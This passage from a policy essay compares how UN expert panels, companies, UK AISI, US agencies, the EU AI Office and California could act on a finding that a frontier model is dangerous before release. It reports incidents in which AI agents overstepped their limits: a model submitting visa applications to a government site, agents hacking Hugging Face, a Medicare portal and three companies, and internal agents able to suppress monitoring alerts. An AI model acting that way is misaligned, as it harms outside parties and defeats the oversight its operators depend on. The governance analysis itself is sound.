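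The UN Panel's report is blunter in places than the Safety Report, which suggests that broad agreement does not always dilute findings. The Panel wrote without qualification that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking". However, it was writing five months after the Safety Report and had more incidents to draw on.

The co-chairs' own statements give some evidence that the Panel softened its text. In the report, the members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions. In the press release, as Xinhua reported it, Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". The members also wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they never connected this to the lack of guarantees, as Bengio did. Ressa called the risks "too high",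 whereas the executive summary calls them "considerable". The Panel may have toned down its co-chairs' views, or it may have kept to what the evidence supported, since there are documented cases of agents breaking instructions but no catastrophe has happened.

Diplomacy may also have affected smaller details of wording. In its list of dominant suppliers, the Panel places Nvidia in the United States but TSMC in "East Asia", without mentioning Taiwan, which the UN does not recognise as a state. However, it also places ASML in "Europe" rather than the Netherlands, so the choice may only be stylistic.

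Researchers can also reach consensus by leaving out the questions they disagree on. The Singapore Consensus aims to summarise the research priorities that AI researchers share. Researchers who disagree sharply about the size of the danger can still agree that somebody should study it, so such a document can be accurate and still give a minister little idea of how worried to be.

Warnings about risk are diluted most when states themselves have to sign them. The declaration from Bletchley referred to "catastrophic" harm, while the one from New Delhi did not mention risk. The larger number of signatories may have contributed, but the American government had also changed between the two summits, and ministers in Seoul had agreed to very specific language. Expert panels whose reports governments cannot edit have so far avoided the worst of this dilution.

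The UN Panel's report doesn't show which members disagreed with its findings. The members declare "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral". A government that dislikes a finding can therefore suggest that some of the 40 experts probably disagreed with it. In its next annual report, due in time for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, the Panel could note objections in footnotes, as the Safety Report does.

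## Who can act on an assessment

Even when assessors agree that a model is dangerous, someone needs the authority to hold it back. Suppose that ten days before a planned release, a tester concludes that a new model would help novices make a known biological weapon and that users could easily get round its safeguards. The company's executives think the safeguards are good enough and want to release it. The outcome depends on where the tester works and which laws apply.

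| Where the case arises | Who must hear of the finding | Who can delay the release | If the company disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | The executives named in its own policy | The executives, or a board that overrules them | Its leadership settles the matter |
| UK AISI | Nobody by law | The company | AISI can advise ministers and publish |
| US federal review | Nobody by law | The company, unless the government uses another power, such as export controls | It can stay out of the review |
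| European Union | The AI Office, through the company's own reports | The European Commission, though lawyers dispute its reach before release | It can challenge a decision in court |
| California | The public, through the company's own reports | The company, unless a court intervenes | The attorney general can sue |

### The company and its board

If the tester works for the developer, executives make the final decision, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI. A board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive, but directors usually learn about a risk from the executives whose decision they would have to question.

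An employee who loses the argument can resign or speak out. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) reports that former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a House of Commons committee in October 2026 that they had left over safety concerns. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. But such a warning would stop a release in ten days only if it embarrassed the company into waiting.

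### Britain and the ten gaps

If the tester works for UK AISI, the institute would tell the developer and could warn ministers, but neither the institute nor ministers have a statutory power to halt the release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) states that AISI is not a regulator. The committee warned that, because developers cooperate voluntarily, the institute cannot count on seeing a new model early or hearing about incidents. Nor does anything ensure a response when the institute's judgement of a model's safety conflicts with the company's, as it does in the example.

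The committee identified ten gaps in British law, several of which would matter before the release. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, and the government has no statutory right to see a model. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release, and nobody has to verify their safety claims independently. Controls on training and internal use are insufficient, and no authority can restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as the publication of a model's weights. When something goes wrong, developers have no duty to report the incident, victims lack adequate redress, and whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

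The committee concluded that no single approach would be enough and proposed combining targeted laws on known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, international cooperation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The duty would probably change the example most, because executives who ignored a credible warning would risk legal liability. But liability alone would not give anyone the power to stop the release.

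Other parliamentarians had already raised similar concerns. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face breach (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate regulation. It also said developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems.

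New British powers would have limited reach, because most leading developers are based abroad. Britain could keep a model off its market, but that would not stop someone abroad from using it to make a weapon.

### The American review and the October demand

The voluntary federal review covers only models with advanced cyber abilities, so it might not apply to the model in the example. Even for a cyber danger, the rules leave little room for a second opinion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the technical assessment and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres do not depend on developers' money, but they work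 under contract for the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

The government can delay a release by other means, as it showed in June when it put two Anthropic models under export controls. This makes the outcome hard to predict, because companies have no published standard to meet and testers can't be sure that a warning about biology would get the same response as one about hacking.

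The government has also demanded that companies report incidents. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic told the White House's Super Intelligence Force that one of its models had misused government systems during testing. The model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and the rest in August, and the department processed none of them. The task force responded in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

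The statement is weaker in law than it sounds. It cites no statute, does not define an incident and specifies no penalty. It invokes the task force's mission and a memorandum of understanding with the developers, apparently the September accord, but none of the accord's four layers requires developers to report incidents to the government. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. A company that ignored the demand would risk angering an administration that controls exports and federal contracts, but it would not clearly have broken the law. The demand also covers only incidents, and a worrying test result may not count as one.

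A week later, three federal agencies supplied some of the missing definitions in a set of voluntary practices. As Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. The agencies also want near misses reported, and they ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and investigate root causes before restarting a system.

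By mid-November the task force was advising agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, for at least 12 months, because the threat of enforcement could discourage companies from sharing information. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports this and cites an administration official. If the account is accurate, the October "mandate" had become a largely voluntary scheme within five weeks.

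The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to answer broader questions about how the government should handle AI. According to Gold, it has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body could settle technical disputes quickly, but the developers it regulated would have founded it.

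None of the three major proposals before Congress is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before an advanced model's release, so the company in the example would no longer win a disagreement by default. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for certain unintended actions by their models, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

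### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories write a safety framework, decide which risks they will accept, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

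Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No other authority considered here has such broad powers written into law specifically for frontier models.

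It is less clear whether the Commission could use those powers within the ten days. The Act excludes research, development and testing that take place before a model reaches the market. In the example, the model is not on the market and has not harmed anyone, so the company could argue that the Act does not cover its internal test results. The Commission would have a better case if the company had already announced a European release, though the company could still launch elsewhere first.

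The summer's incidents will test the limits of the exemption. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found the documents they had already disclosed insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal cases could open that month or in January. Faisal's summary of that report, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), explains the Commission's argument that the exemption no longer applies once an escaping agent affects people outside the laboratory. That argument fits the Hugging Face breach much better than it fits an unreleased model that has stayed inside the company.

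What companies must report is also in dispute. OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, but Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding.

The AI Office will also have to choose its cases carefully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

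### California's law and its lawsuit

SB 53 would require the company to publish information about its risk assessment and follow its own framework, but it would not make the company wait. The attorney general could seek a fine if the framework ruled out a release without effective safeguards against biological weapons, but would have a much harder case if the framework left the adequacy of safeguards to the executives' judgement.

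The law's reporting rules would not help either, because no incident has happened yet. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. They allow 72 hours and define an incident in essentially the same way. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet it.

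California therefore turned to older and more general law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach and had served a subpoena on OpenAI by the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes two main claims: that OpenAI misled people about its safety, and that by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards it became a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that harms or endangers the general public. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

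California calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it does not show whether OpenAI's own precautions were adequate.

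If California wins, a court could supervise how OpenAI develops and tests its models, which is more than SB 53 allows the state to do. But Bonta filed the suit four months after the breach, and a judgment may take much longer. Federal criminal law offers little help because the main anti-hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally broke into a computer. Fischer and Presta note that this is hard to prove when an AI agent acted on its own.

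### Why the laws still rest on self-assessment

In both California and the EU, the company writes the framework, runs most of the tests and makes the first judgement about risk. The state checks this work and can punish failures. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise. To ease the evidence dilemma, the law also requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and a California state agency.

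An AI regulator rarely has a second source to check a company's report against, so it may not notice what the company left out. In many countries, people also fill in their own income tax returns and the tax office audits some of them, but the tax office can compare each return with records from employers and banks.

Companies have sometimes been slow to disclose incidents. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. GovAI observes that, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned about recent incidents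 from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies' own disclosures.

GovAI recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants developers to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent back to its operator, and plan and complete repairs. For serious cases, it recommends an independent investigation, which the EU does not currently require. These changes would give regulators more to check without requiring them to repeat every test. However, a regulator in the example could have complete information and still lack the power to delay the release.

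### Objections to compulsory powers

Delay is the most practical objection. A regulator with few staff could hold up a useful model for months, including one that helps defenders find flaws in their own software. Lawmakers could set a deadline so that the company could go ahead unless the regulator objected within, say, 30 days. Many countries already review company mergers in roughly this way. The deadline would help only if the regulator had enough skilled testers to reach a sound judgement in time.

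Businesses also complain about uncertainty. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one speaker objected that companies had to prepare for "potentially heavy-handed measures" while the government left them "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This objection is a good argument against vague plans for regulation, but it can also support a clear law. American developers already face sudden restrictions on releases, with no published criteria, and under a statute they could at least know what to expect.

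Compliance is a particular concern for smaller firms, because start-ups often cannot afford the compliance departments that large developers can. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, a House of Lords committee warned in its report on large language models of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the biggest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Legislators can reduce the burden by exempting small developers. SB 53, for example, applies its main duties only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. But a small company could also build a dangerous model, especially as training becomes cheaper, so a threshold based only on revenue would eventually miss some dangerous models.

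Secrecy is harder to deal with. A regulator that collects dangerous test results and trade secrets becomes an attractive target for spies. Hoefer also warns that a candid report can be used against the company that wrote it. In California's lawsuit, for example, Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and other companies may respond by disclosing less in their reports.

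GovAI suggests a trial of safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and honest reports. But if a company could escape all liability by reporting an incident, it would have less reason to prevent one. A narrower rule could stop courts from using the report as evidence but leave the company liable for what it did.

Opponents also argue that compulsory powers would handicap a country's own developers while foreign rivals carried on. A law can partly avoid this by applying to every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based, as the EU's does. But no national authority can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded from abroad, and a government that believes it is in a race may not want to slow its own companies. For these reasons, some supporters of national powers also want an international agreement.

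### A convention during Britain's G20 presidency

Alongside its November report, the Commons committee published a call for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The G20 has an advantage over the Network of testing institutes because it includes both China and the United States.

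The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Britain could use its G20 presidency to build support for a convention, but countries would have to negotiate, sign and ratify it separately. The United States and China would both have reasons to resist inspections of their leading developers. Switzerland's government has already opposed a parliamentary motion to begin work on a binding agreement at the Geneva summit in June 2027.

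A convention could require countries to create powers that Britain lacks, such as the power to access models before release and to delay their release. It could also require countries to warn each other about dangerous models, so that the authorities in a developer's home country would learn of a danger found in London. The committee is still collecting evidence and has not published a draft that specifies who could stop a release or what would happen if a developer refused.
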